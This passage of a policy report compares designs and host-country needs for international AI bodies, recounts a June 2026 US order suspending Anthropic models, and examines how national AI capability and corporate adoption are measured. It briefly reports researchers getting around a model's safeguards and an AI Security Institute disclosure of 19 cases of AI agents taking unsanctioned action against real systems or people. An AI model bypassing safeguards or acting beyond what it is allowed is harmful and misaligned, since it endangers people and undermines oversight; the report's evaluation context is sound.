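None of this would compel a government to comply, so Belfield adds a treaty called the Secure Chips Agreement. Its members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries the agency had found compliant. A country that broke the rules would lose its supply until it complied again. The precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to states that do not meet IAEA safeguards.

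The threat could work because advanced chips become obsolete within years or even months, which makes them hard to stockpile. Many steps in the supply chain also depend on only one to three companies, concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. By comparison, between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control. Belfield thinks a basic registry of advanced chips could begin with reports from only six companies.

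Control of the chip supply would matter more to the agency than its location. The agency could rent offices in another capital if its host expelled it, but if Taiwan or the Netherlands left the agreement, the remaining members might no longer be able to cut off the chip supply of a country that broke the rules. A chip-producing country such as South Korea would contribute the same leverage whether the headquarters were in Seoul or Vienna, so its chip industry is a reason to want it as a member but only a weak reason to choose it as host.

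However, the scheme has two weaknesses. First, it would give the agency little leverage over the United States, which controls much of the supply chain and has many of the data centres inspectors would most want to see. Belfield expects the first members would probably be American allies, without China. Second, the plan assumes that more computing power will keep producing better models, and Belfield accepts that large advances in algorithms would weaken the case. Withholding chips may also delay a country without stopping it. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, yet Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes freely downloadable Chinese models as near the frontier.

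### Bodies that work with the models themselves

The collaborative would help countries that commercial developers serve poorly. Ho and colleagues compare it to Gavi, which funds vaccination in poorer countries. The collaborative could buy access to AI from companies, pay for technology suited to local languages and needs, or develop models itself.

A collaborative that only bought access to a model would need negotiators, people who understand the users, and the legal standing to sign contracts. The developer could keep the model on its own servers. Ho and colleagues doubt that access alone would achieve much without education and infrastructure, so staff would do much of their work in the recipient countries rather than at headquarters.

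Security becomes far more important if the collaborative holds a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who copies the weights has copied the model, including its ability to help with cyberattacks or weapons. The collaborative would have to restrict where the weights could go, and might have to exclude governments likely to use them for hostile purposes. These restrictions would conflict with its aim of spreading the technology widely.

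The safety project would be a research laboratory modelled on CERN. It would bring together leading researchers and engineers and give them substantial computing power, as well as access to advanced models under agreements with the models' developers. How much access it needs depends on the research.

- Researchers can develop tests for dangerous capabilities, or try to break a model's safeguards, through an API, a connection that lets outsiders send requests to a model on the developer's servers.
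- Researchers who study a model's internal workings need its weights and the details of its design, although Ho and colleagues think they may not need the newest model.

The first kind of work could be done almost anywhere. The second requires a building secure enough to satisfy the developer, but using older models makes an agreement more likely. Companies would still worry that visiting researchers might steal the weights or imitate the model by collecting its answers. In response, the project could limit its membership and divide up information internally.

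Ho and colleagues also worry that the project would draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they can watch development closely and influence it. They suggest joint appointments, which would be easier to arrange near the companies. This gives the United States an advantage as a site, though scientists can also divide their time between countries.

### A joint developer and a fourteen-person institute

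The most demanding proposal, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), is for a group of middle powers to build frontier models together. Its lead drafter was at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. At the other extreme, *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) proposes a small independent institute to study how AI could be governed at all. Scott Wallsten heads the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington.

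| | Oxford blueprint | Wallsten's institute |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Build frontier models | Study competition, incentives and rules |
| Cost | One leading training run: $0.5 billion (2025) to $6.6 billion (2028). One leading computing cluster: $3 billion to $20.6 billion | About $12 million a year |
| Staff | A critical mass of leading researchers and engineers | About 14 resident scholars |
| Models | Its own | No access to proprietary models |
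| Site | A few core facilities among the members | Away from political capitals |

At the blueprint's 2025 price, a single training run would cost as much as funding Wallsten's institute for about 40 years. The blueprint's figures cover one run or one cluster, and a leading developer may need several a year. Abecassis and colleagues started from estimates for two models by the company xAI and assumed that training costs would grow 2.4-fold a year and cluster costs 1.9-fold. They warn that this method is unreliable, and their training figure, which omits salaries, may well be too low. They projected about $1.1 billion for a leading run in 2026, but cite a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive of $5 billion to $10 billion.

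The argument for sharing these costs is that training a model costs the same however many people later use it. A summary of the plan, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, compares training to writing a book and everyday use to printing copies. Members would share the training, and each would run the model for its own use. Some training could also run across several countries' data centres, with each country keeping its data at home. Abecassis and colleagues still want a few core facilities, because researchers benefit from working together and concentrated computing power performs slightly better.

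A country hosting a core facility would therefore have to supply a very large data centre and protect it. The secretariat could be in another member state that does neither. For computing power, the plan relies heavily on the EU, which had committed more than €20 billion, and on five planned "gigafactories" with over 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. That date now looks optimistic because, according to Brookings, the European Commission opened the tender only on 30 July 2026, for up to seven sites, and member states are still competing to host them.

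Abecassis and colleagues point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who left for American companies long ago. The partnership would have to persuade them to come back, and they may care more about good salaries and a famous laboratory than about which member state is the host.

Wallsten's institute would need almost none of these things. Its model is RAND, the American research organisation whose scholars developed much of the theory of nuclear deterrence. Wallsten argues that they did not need enriched uranium for that work, and that scholars of AI governance likewise do not need model weights or training data to study why companies and governments keep or break their promises. Without that access, the institute would also avoid intellectual property disputes and would not depend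 on the goodwill of the companies it studies.

An endowment that donors could not take back, a separate board and distance from political capitals would protect the body's independence. As warnings, Wallsten cites Oxford University's closure of its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024 and the US government's decision to rename its AI Safety Institute and change its mission less than two years after creating it. Wallsten adds that large shared laboratories invite political battles over location, funding and control. One proposed laboratory, a European "CERN for AI", would have €35 billion and 3,000 staff.

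The argument is convincing for the institute's research on incentives, but less so for its planned analyses of AI accidents, which are meant to establish facts everyone accepts, because the relevant records usually belong to the company involved. The institute would need some cooperation from the company or a law that compels disclosure, though it would not need the model's weights.

### The cut-off of June 2026

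In June 2026 a US government order showed how quickly a body that relies on foreign models could lose them. On 9 June the American company Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with weaker safeguards, for a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals from both. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees.

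Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. The company replied that weaker models could find the same software flaws, but it trained a new filter to block the technique.

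The government eased its restrictions in stages, first letting Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations on 26 June. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on the evening of 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Users around the world regained access to that model the next day, while Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5 for its international partners.

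Allied governments had no special protection. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the EU obtained an offer of access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and lost it within days. An 18-day interruption would hardly have affected an expert commission, but it would have forced a safety project to stop if it was in the middle of testing a model.

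A company can also refuse access without being ordered to. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before the June release. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* summarises a Financial Times report that in September Anthropic declined to give the institute the newer Mythos 5.1 for pre-release testing, although similar American organisations received it. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* noted that the EU's cybersecurity agency also lacked access. The British institute's well-qualified evaluators and public money were not enough to secure the model.

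### Could international legal status prevent a cut-off?

The usual privileges and immunities would not have helped in June, because they restrain only how the host treats the organisation itself. The US government gave its order to Anthropic, a private supplier, and did not have to sue, search or tax any of the users. A headquarters agreement between Switzerland and an AI body, for example, would not oblige an American company to keep serving the body or the US government to permit the service.

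Moving the body to the United States would not solve the problem either. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. It also warns companies about "deemed exports", in which a foreign employee's use of a controlled model counts as an export even inside the United States. Unless the US government exempted them, the many foreigners working at an international secretariat in New York would lose access just as their colleagues in Geneva would.

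A treaty that the United States joined could include such an exception. The US government could promise to license a body's staff to use certain models, or to give notice before withdrawing permission. After the June episode, researchers at the University of Surrey recommended that governments negotiate guarantees of access with one another instead of relying on commercial contracts. Such guarantees would protect a body better than a host can, but governments usually keep a national security exception in agreements on trade in sensitive technology, and national security was the reason for the June order.

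Even a firm promise from the US government would cover only the government's own actions, and the September refusal came from the company. A testing body would therefore want two agreements, one in which the government promises not to block access and one in which the developer promises to provide it. Neither agreement has to come from the host country unless the host is the United States.

The body could also keep a copy of a model on its own servers, where a supplier could not switch it off remotely. Immunity would then have some value, because it could stop the host's authorities from seizing the servers. The body would still need the developer's consent and any necessary export licence to obtain the copy, which would soon be less capable than the newest models. Brookings recommends open-weight models, which anyone can download, as a fallback when governments restrict proprietary ones.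 These would suit much research on how models work, but they could not replace early tests of a new American model.

Building models jointly would remove the dependence on foreign models but not on foreign chips. Brookings gives the example of Noetra, a Japanese project to develop models for robotics and industry. Its planned cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so it will remain exposed to American jurisdiction. The Oxford blueprint has the same weakness, which Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge. An export ban would probably not disable chips that a partnership had already installed, but it could stop the partnership from buying the next generation.

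### Needs by type of body

In the table, "essential" means the body could not do its main work unless the host country supplied the item. "Useful" means local supply would help, but the body could manage with another source. "Irrelevant" means local supply would make little difference. The ratings are judgements based on the tasks described above, not rules that any government has adopted.

| Type of body | AI specialists already in the country | Frontier developer in the country | Large-scale computing power | High-security facilities | Legal status and immunities |
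|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert commission | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Useful |
| Standard-setter without inspections | Useful | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Useful | Useful |
| Inspection agency (Belfield) | Useful | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Essential | Essential |
| Access collaborative | Useful | Useful | Useful | Useful | Essential |
| Joint safety project | Useful | Useful | Useful | Essential | Useful |
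| Joint frontier developer, core facility | Useful | Irrelevant | Essential | Essential | Essential |
| Small research institute (Wallsten) | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |

Having a frontier developer in the host country is rated "useful" for the safety project. This is the most debatable rating, but it seems right. Researchers would benefit from working near the people who build the models, and in September American testers received a model that British testers did not. However, the project needs an agreement with the developer wherever the project is based, and under the June order even a laboratory in California would have lost access for its foreign staff. The project's computing power could likewise be in another member state, with researchers connecting to it remotely.

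Inspectors don't need a frontier developer nearby to understand what they are inspecting, because they can learn that on visits. An agency housed beside the companies it inspects might also find it harder to convince other governments of its independence. For the joint developer, the rating is "irrelevant" because the partnership exists for countries that have no frontier company. A weaker local company would still help by training engineers, which the first column covers.

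The collaborative's security rating would rise to "essential" if it held model weights instead of buying access. Its legal rating is already "essential" because it would have to sign contracts and hold members' money, and the World Bank's doubts about the Green Climate Fund show how an unclear legal status can hinder an international body. The safety project could manage with less legal support from its host, since Ho and colleagues say it need not be intergovernmental. Legal support would be essential for a core facility for joint development, because several governments would own a valuable model on one government's territory, and the other owners would want protection against the host.

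## How a country's frontier model capability is measured

Analysts measure a country's frontier capability indirectly, by measuring models and chips and assigning each one to a country. They mostly use four measures: the training compute of a country's models, the models' scores on benchmark tests, the number of "notable" models, and the country's share of the world's AI computing power. Much of the data comes from one research group, Epoch AI. Universities, think tanks and the US central bank all reuse its figures, so when several publications agree on a number, they may be repeating the same estimate.

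### Training compute

For most language models, training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and calculating how to correct the parameter takes about four more operations.

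A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes about

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 operations.

An outsider can also estimate the same training compute from the number of chips and the length of the run. Suppose a developer has 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations per second, and keeps them working at 40% of that speed. Together they perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second and finish the training run in about 26 days. Multiplying that rate by the length of the run gives the training compute.

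Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes the Epoch database, explains that Epoch uses the developer's own figure for training compute where one exists and otherwise estimates it. The figure covers both initial training and later fine-tuning. If the hardware and architecture are both unknown, Epoch can infer compute from benchmark results, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index. In those cases, compute is not independent evidence of capability, because the estimate is itself based on capability.

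Such estimates matter more now that developers disclose less. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their largest models. Stanford HAI finds that American models still use more training compute than Chinese ones, but says it cannot fully substantiate the recent comparison because the American developers have not reported their figures. When the commentator Dror Poleg added up Epoch's estimates by country in August 2026, the United States and China accounted for nearly all the training compute in the database.

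### The 10^26 threshold and twenty AI middle powers

California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI transparency, sets a threshold for this measure. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general model that others can build on) trained with more than 10^26 operations. The model in the example uses about one-eleventh of that. Trained on the same 15 trillion tokens, it would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach the threshold.

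The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The example model falls 10% short, and training it on another two trillion tokens would put it above the threshold. A country could therefore have a developer subject to the EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models but no frontier developer by California's definition.

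*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, an August 2026 working paper by Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, uses California's threshold of 10^26 operations to help decide which jurisdictions count as AI middle powers. A middle power must have no frontier developer, meaning that no company headquartered there had trained a general-purpose model at or above that threshold by 30 July 2026, according to published third-party estimates of compute. It must also have some influence over how companies deploy models, through its market, its regional weight or its regulation.

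The sample consists of the EU and 19 others: four in Europe (France, Germany, Switzerland and the UK), five in South and East Asia (India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan), two in the Middle East (Israel and the United Arab Emirates), three in Africa (Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa), four in the Americas (Brazil, Canada, Chile and Peru), and Australia. Earlier writers reserved the term for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues dropped the wealth criterion because it would have excluded Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the sample's most demanding duties for AI providers.

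France and Canada are borderline cases. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train and release general-purpose models, but outside estimates put their training runs below 10^26 FLOP. Each country's classification therefore depends on estimates that the companies may never have confirmed, and a single larger training run could change it.

Crossing the threshold would not necessarily bring either country to the frontier. The threshold is fixed, while the leading models keep growing and computation keeps getting cheaper. A French model trained with slightly more than 10^26 operations in 2028 might count as a frontier model under California law but be ordinary for its time. A cleverly designed model could also come close to the leaders with less compute. The test is useful because anyone can apply it to an estimate in the same way, but it measures the size of a training run rather than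 the capability of the model.

### Benchmark scores and the Epoch index

Analysts have to test models to compare what they can do, because more compute does not guarantee a better model. The open model OLMo 3.1 Think 32B has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4, from the American company xAI, yet Stanford HAI reports comparable results for the two on several benchmarks.

Individual benchmarks soon become too easy to separate the best models. The Epoch Capabilities Index therefore combines 41 of them into one scale. Epoch AI borrowed the method, called item response theory, from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams. The calculation assigns each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. The expected score on a benchmark, as a fraction of full marks, is then

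1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

If a model's capability (C) equals the benchmark's difficulty (D), the expected score is 50%. If a(C − D) is 2, where a is the benchmark's slope, the expected score is about 88%. A steep slope means a small gain in capability raises the score a lot.

Epoch estimates model capability and benchmark difficulty together. A benchmark gets a high difficulty score if models that do well on other benchmarks do badly on it, and a model gets a high capability score if it does well on difficult benchmarks. Epoch can compare two models that were never given the same benchmark, as long as other models' results link the benchmarks they were given. The method also produces an uncertainty range for each estimate.

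The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses arbitrary units. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5, at its medium setting, 150. The 20-point gap does not mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable, just as 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10.

The index also rates models rather than countries, so an analyst comparing countries has to pick each one's best model and ignore the rest. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) makes this kind of comparison on a different scale, and puts Anthropic's top model 2.7% ahead of its best Chinese rival in March 2026. That figure is already old, because Fable 5 was released three months later.

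There is less evidence on countries below the two leaders. Epoch staff have said they tend to test frontier models first, so their coverage of smaller ones is patchier. Most models from middle powers are small by frontier standards, so a missing or uncertain score for a Korean or Canadian model may reflect the testers' priorities as much as the model's quality.

### Counts of notable models

Politicians can cite a count of models more easily than a position on a statistical scale. The AI Index counts the models that Epoch's curators consider notable, for instance because they advanced the state of the art, are historically significant or are highly cited. It published its figures for 2025 in April 2026 and has since revised some of them upwards.

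| Country or territory | Notable models of 2025, April report | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 59 |
| China | 30 | 35 |
| South Korea | 5 | 8 |
| Canada | 1 | |
| France | 1 | |
| Hong Kong | 1 | |
| United Kingdom | 1 | |

Stanford HAI now gives the revised, higher numbers for the United States and China on the chapter's web page. Epoch's database is a curated selection, and Epoch keeps adding older models to it, so the totals for a past year can keep rising.

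Ten days after the April report came out, South Korea's science ministry announced that it had asked Stanford for additional verification and that the country's count would rise to eight, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* (2026). Five of the eight came from a government programme to develop domestic foundation models (Digital Today, 2026). The ministry may well have been right about the omissions, but governments that don't know which of their models are missing, or lack the staff to ask, can't improve their counts this way.

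South Korea ranked third with either number, but it is also on the list of jurisdictions without a frontier developer. Both can be true because a notable model need not be large. Three of the eight Korean models have "32B" in their names, for 32 billion parameters. Training a model of that size, even on 15 trillion tokens, would take about 2.9 × 10^24 operations, or about 1/35 of California's threshold. Third place therefore shows that South Korea has an active group of developers, but gives little indication of how far it is behind the United States and China.

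Another count uses a compute threshold instead of the curators' judgement. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* includes models trained with more than 10^23 operations, which would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. This avoids arguments about which models are notable, but the threshold is a thousand times lower than California's.

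### National shares of computing power

The fourth measure concerns the chips that train and run models. Analysts usually count different chips in "H100 equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100s that would provide the same computing power. The world had 17.1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Stanford HAI.

The latest national estimates of AI computing power come from customs records. Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, so Epoch AI can track them from there to the countries that import them. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reported in October 2026 that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share is rising. It was 78% of new computing power in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026).

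China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, nearly twice its share of computing power, which implies that its average AI chip is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. 何 attributes this to export controls and China's reliance on weaker chips. A bidder could truthfully cite either share.

Several older or differently defined shares are also in circulation.

| Source | What it counts | United States | China | Others |
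|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch, May 2025 | Performance of known chip clusters, by location | About 75% | 15% | About 10% |
| Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025 | The same Epoch data | 75% | 15% | EU 5% |
| Tony Blair Institute, January 2026 | Computing capacity, citing Epoch | 75% | 15% | About 10% |
| Tony Blair Institute, same report | "AI data-centre capacity" | Over 90%, with China | | Under 10% |
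| Epoch, October 2026 | Computing power received since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | About 18% |
| Epoch, October 2026 | New computing power, first half of 2026 | 78% | | |

The first four rows describe the same situation. The Oxford blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues gives 75% for the United States, 15% for China and 5% for the EU, which leaves about 5% for everyone else. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (2026) combines the United States and China and says they control "more than 90 per cent", but its own breakdown adds up to about 90%, so the "more than" is probably loose rounding.

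These figures all rely on Epoch's data on where known clusters were located in May 2025. The US Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds, because they cover only verified systems and China reveals little about its infrastructure. Coverage of other countries is incomplete too. A chart in the blueprint shows about 1.4 million H100 equivalents for the United States, China and the rest of the G7 together, which is less than a tenth of Stanford's world total for about the same time. The 75% and 15% are therefore shares of a sample, and could overstate or understate either country's actual share.

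The customs estimates should cover more of the chips, but smuggling makes them less certain. In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. A rough calculation from these figures and Stanford's world total puts China's share between 9% and 17%. The published shares of 10% and 15% both fall within that range, so the difference between them is weak evidence of a decline.

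The unit of measurement also affects a country's share. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch's data on who owns chips and measures in gigawatts of electrical power, which gives China about 11%. Less efficient chips need more electricity for the same work, so a country that relies on them has a larger share in gigawatts than in operations per second. Figures in operations per second normally use the manufacturer's rated speed, which Epoch warns in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* may not reflect real performance. This caution applies especially to China, where the domestic company Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of computing power.

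A country's share of the world's AI computing power is also a weak measure of its ability to train one very large model. Epoch AI concludes that most of this computing power probably does not go to frontier developers. A country's chips may also be spread over many sites. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

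### Which country gets the credit

Each of the four measures needs a rule for assigning models or chips to countries, and the rules differ. The choice of rule can matter for a laboratory such as Google DeepMind, which is in London but has a parent company in California. The AI Index assigns a model to a country if at least one author of the paper that introduced it works at an institution there, and it counts the model more than once if the authors work in several countries. In its tally by organisation, it lists DeepMind's research under Google. Poleg instead divides the compute of a multinational model equally among the countries involved.

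Schwab and colleagues assign developers to countries by headquarters and list the UK among the jurisdictions without a frontier developer, which makes sense only if DeepMind counts as part of an American company. Counting it that way seems better for questions of corporate control, since the parent company decides where the laboratory's models go. But it is misleading about expertise, because the researchers live in London and a British government body or an international secretariat could hire them.

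Counting chips raises the same problem. Epoch's cluster database has separate columns for the country, owner and users of each site. For a planned one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi, part of the Stargate project, it lists the United Arab Emirates as the country and OpenAI as the user. Epoch guesses, very roughly by its own account, that the site will have the computing power of 2.5 million H100s. That is more than the roughly two million that Epoch's smuggling estimate implies for all of China at the end of 2025. If the site is built, ranking countries by where chips are located will make the Emirates a major AI power, while ranking them by who uses the chips will add the same chips to the American total.

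Epoch AI calculated that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The share located in the United States is similar, at 72%, but the two figures do not cover exactly the same chips, because the five companies have data centres abroad and other firms own large clusters in the United States. Ownership also does not show who uses the chips, since most frontier developers rent the ones they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. American export rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent computing power outside China, and Epoch AI excludes that computing power from its smuggling estimates.

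Further down the supply chain, a country's position also depends on whether its companies or its territory are counted. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the chain into 137 elements and records which countries have a position in each. Switzerland has nine positions through companies headquartered there and one through production and operations on its territory. Vietnam has one through its companies and four through its territory, including the assembly and testing of chips. Liu and Turobov caution that neither kind of link establishes government control.

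Open-weight models are the hardest to assign to a country, because developers elsewhere can modify them. Suppose a company in Singapore takes a Chinese model that took 9 × 10^24 operations to train and adapts it with another 9 × 10^22. Epoch's definition of training compute includes both stages, so the adapted model's total is about 9.1 × 10^24. If a national tally credits that model to Singapore, 99% of the credited computation took place in China. Crediting China with everything would also be wrong, since the Chinese developer had no part in the adaptation, which may have changed how the model behaves.

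Adapting an existing model can require real skill, and the result may work better for a local language or industry than any frontier model. But adapting a model does not show that a company could have trained the original. A government that presents an adapted model as evidence of national capability should name the original model.

### What the measures say about the power to govern

The location of a developer's headquarters bears most directly on governing, because a state can impose duties on a company within its jurisdiction while a model is still in training. A middle power has to govern models whose developers it "cannot license or tax", in the words of Schwab and colleagues. The US government used its power over a domestic developer in the June 2026 order against Anthropic, and it would have had the same power over a less capable American model.

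Computing power on a country's territory gives the government weaker control over models. The government can regulate the buildings and electricity supply and, in an extreme case, seize the machines. But the operator may be able to move the work to another country, and the model's owner may never have been subject to local law.

A state can have either kind of power without using it or knowing how to. The EU has no frontier developer by the 10^26 test, yet it is the only jurisdiction among the twenty with a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. South Korea, which has eight notable models, has no such duty, and neither does the UK. Across the sample, only 22% of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues identified are in binding law. Legal authority does not increase with capability, at least among countries below the frontier.

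One objection is that the EU's authority exists mainly on paper. The analyst Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues discuss, points to repeated delays in applying the AI Act and considers its enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile. On this view, a state without a frontier company should concentrate on how people use models within its borders. The mapping cannot settle the dispute because it records what the rules require without testing whether companies obey them.

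The four measures also miss technical expertise in government. The UK had one notable model in the April count, but its AI Security Institute tests the leading American models. In July 2026 the institute disclosed 19 cases, over ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. Finding them required skilled evaluators and access to the models, which counts of models or chips do not measure. Such expertise would be valuable to an international testing body, but it does not give the British government power over the developers. Almost none of the evaluation bodies that Schwab and colleagues found in the twenty jurisdictions have legal power to act on their results.

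## How corporate AI adoption is measured, and why bidders cite it

A country can have high corporate AI adoption without having a frontier developer, so adoption is an attractive statistic for AI middle powers to cite in a bid, and some analysts advise them to compete on it. The usual measure is a survey in which firms report whether they use AI. The results depend heavily on how the question is worded and on whether statisticians count firms or employees. Published rates for the United States around the end of 2025 range from 18% to 78%.

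### What statistical offices ask

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, coordinates an annual survey that national offices carry out with nearly identical questionnaires. In the English version of its *Survey on ICT Usage and E-commerce in Enterprises 2026* (2026), Statistics Norway asks, "Does your enterprise use any of the following Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies?" The question lists eight types, including text analysis, speech recognition, image generation and self-driving vehicles. A firm that ticks any of them counts as a user, even if it uses only a free chatbot. Ireland's Central Statistics Office (2026) uses a questionnaire with the same title and almost the same wording.

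The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks. Its sample represents all employers except farms, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026), so even a shop with one employee can be included. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) contrasts this with simple tasks such as drafting emails. The Bureau then changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions".

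The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), by economists at the bank and several universities, shows that the measured rate jumped from about 10% to 17%. The rate rose because firms could now report using AI in marketing, finance and administration, not because they had suddenly bought more of it.

In October 2026, following an executive order, the Bureau changed the wording again. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)", as the programmer Willison (2026) notes in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. This time the rate barely moved, from 24.6% in the last survey with the old wording to 24.2% in the first with the new one, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of the official figures by the consultancy Kent Applied.

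The OECD compiles figures from national surveys, so the average in the table below combines answers to questions that are similar but not always the same. *AI measurement in ICT usage surveys*, an OECD review, compares the definitions and questions that national offices use.

| Area | What firms report | Firms covered | Latest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Use of any of eight listed technologies | 10 or more employees | 19.95% (2025) |
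| United States | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | All employers except farms | 25.0% (two weeks to 1 November 2026) |
| OECD members | Use of AI, as each country defines it | Normally 10 or more employees | 20.2% (2025) |

The EU average comes from the Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). The OECD rate has more than doubled from 8.7% in 2023, and 52.0% of large firms use AI compared with 17.4% of small ones (OECD, 2026).

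Both 2025 figures are probably well below current use. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports a rise of 17 percentage points in one year. In 2025 the highest rate in the EU was Denmark's 42% and the lowest was Romania's 5.2%, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. A bidder that compares its own 2026 rate with other countries' 2025 rates could rank itself several places too high.

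### Why American and European rates are hard to compare

The surveys behind the EU and US rates differ in more than their dates, even though the rates look similar. Among EU firms that use AI, 35% use it for marketing or sales and only about 21% for production. The St. Louis Fed economists calculated that the European rate for any purpose was on average five times the rate for production alone. In early 2025, when the Census Bureau was still asking about production, about 7% of American firms reported using AI for it. The European ratio implied that about 34% would report using AI for any purpose.

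When the Bureau asked about any business function, the result was only half the predicted rate. The economists suggest that the European list of eight technologies reminds firms of uses that a general question misses. Two longer Census questionnaires, one with more technologies and one with more business functions, found higher rates, which supports this explanation. But the missed prediction is also a reason to doubt that the European ratio applies to the United States.

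Surveys of workers find that Americans are more likely than Europeans to use AI at work, whereas the firm surveys put European firms ahead. American and European officials could each cite a sound survey that favours their side.

Respondents may also find questions about AI use increasingly hard to answer. The ITU's *Measuring AI uptake in the EU surveys on ICT usage* (2025), a set of slides from a statistics symposium, notes that many tools now contain AI or claim to, so firms may not know what counts. In the Census survey, about a tenth of respondents in late 2025 said they did not know whether their business used AI.

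### Counting firms or counting employees

Most firms are small, but large firms use AI more and employ a large share of workers. The adoption rate can therefore double if it is weighted by employees instead of counting every firm equally. Suppose a country has 1,000 firms, and 15% of the small ones, 30% of the medium-sized ones and 60% of the large ones use AI.

| Staff per firm | Firms | Firms using AI | Employees | Employees at firms using AI |
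|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 900 | 135 | 9,000 | 1,350 |
| 100 | 90 | 27 | 9,000 | 2,700 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 6 | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 168 | 28,000 | 10,050 |

The adoption rate is 168 / 1,000 = 16.8% of firms, or 10,050 / 28,000 = 35.9% when weighted by employment. The six large firms that use AI make up 0.6% of all firms but employ 21% of the workforce.

Leaving out small firms can also raise a survey's adoption rate. South Korea's annual survey of business activities, for example, mainly covers companies with at least 50 regular employees. With that cut-off, a survey of the imaginary country would count 33 users among 100 firms, or 33%. A government could truthfully publish any of the three percentages, though the highest is more than twice the lowest.

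None of these figures is the share of employees who use AI. If one department of a 1,000-person company uses it, all 1,000 employees count as working at a firm that has adopted AI. If a fifth of the employees at such firms used AI, about 7% of all employees would be using it.

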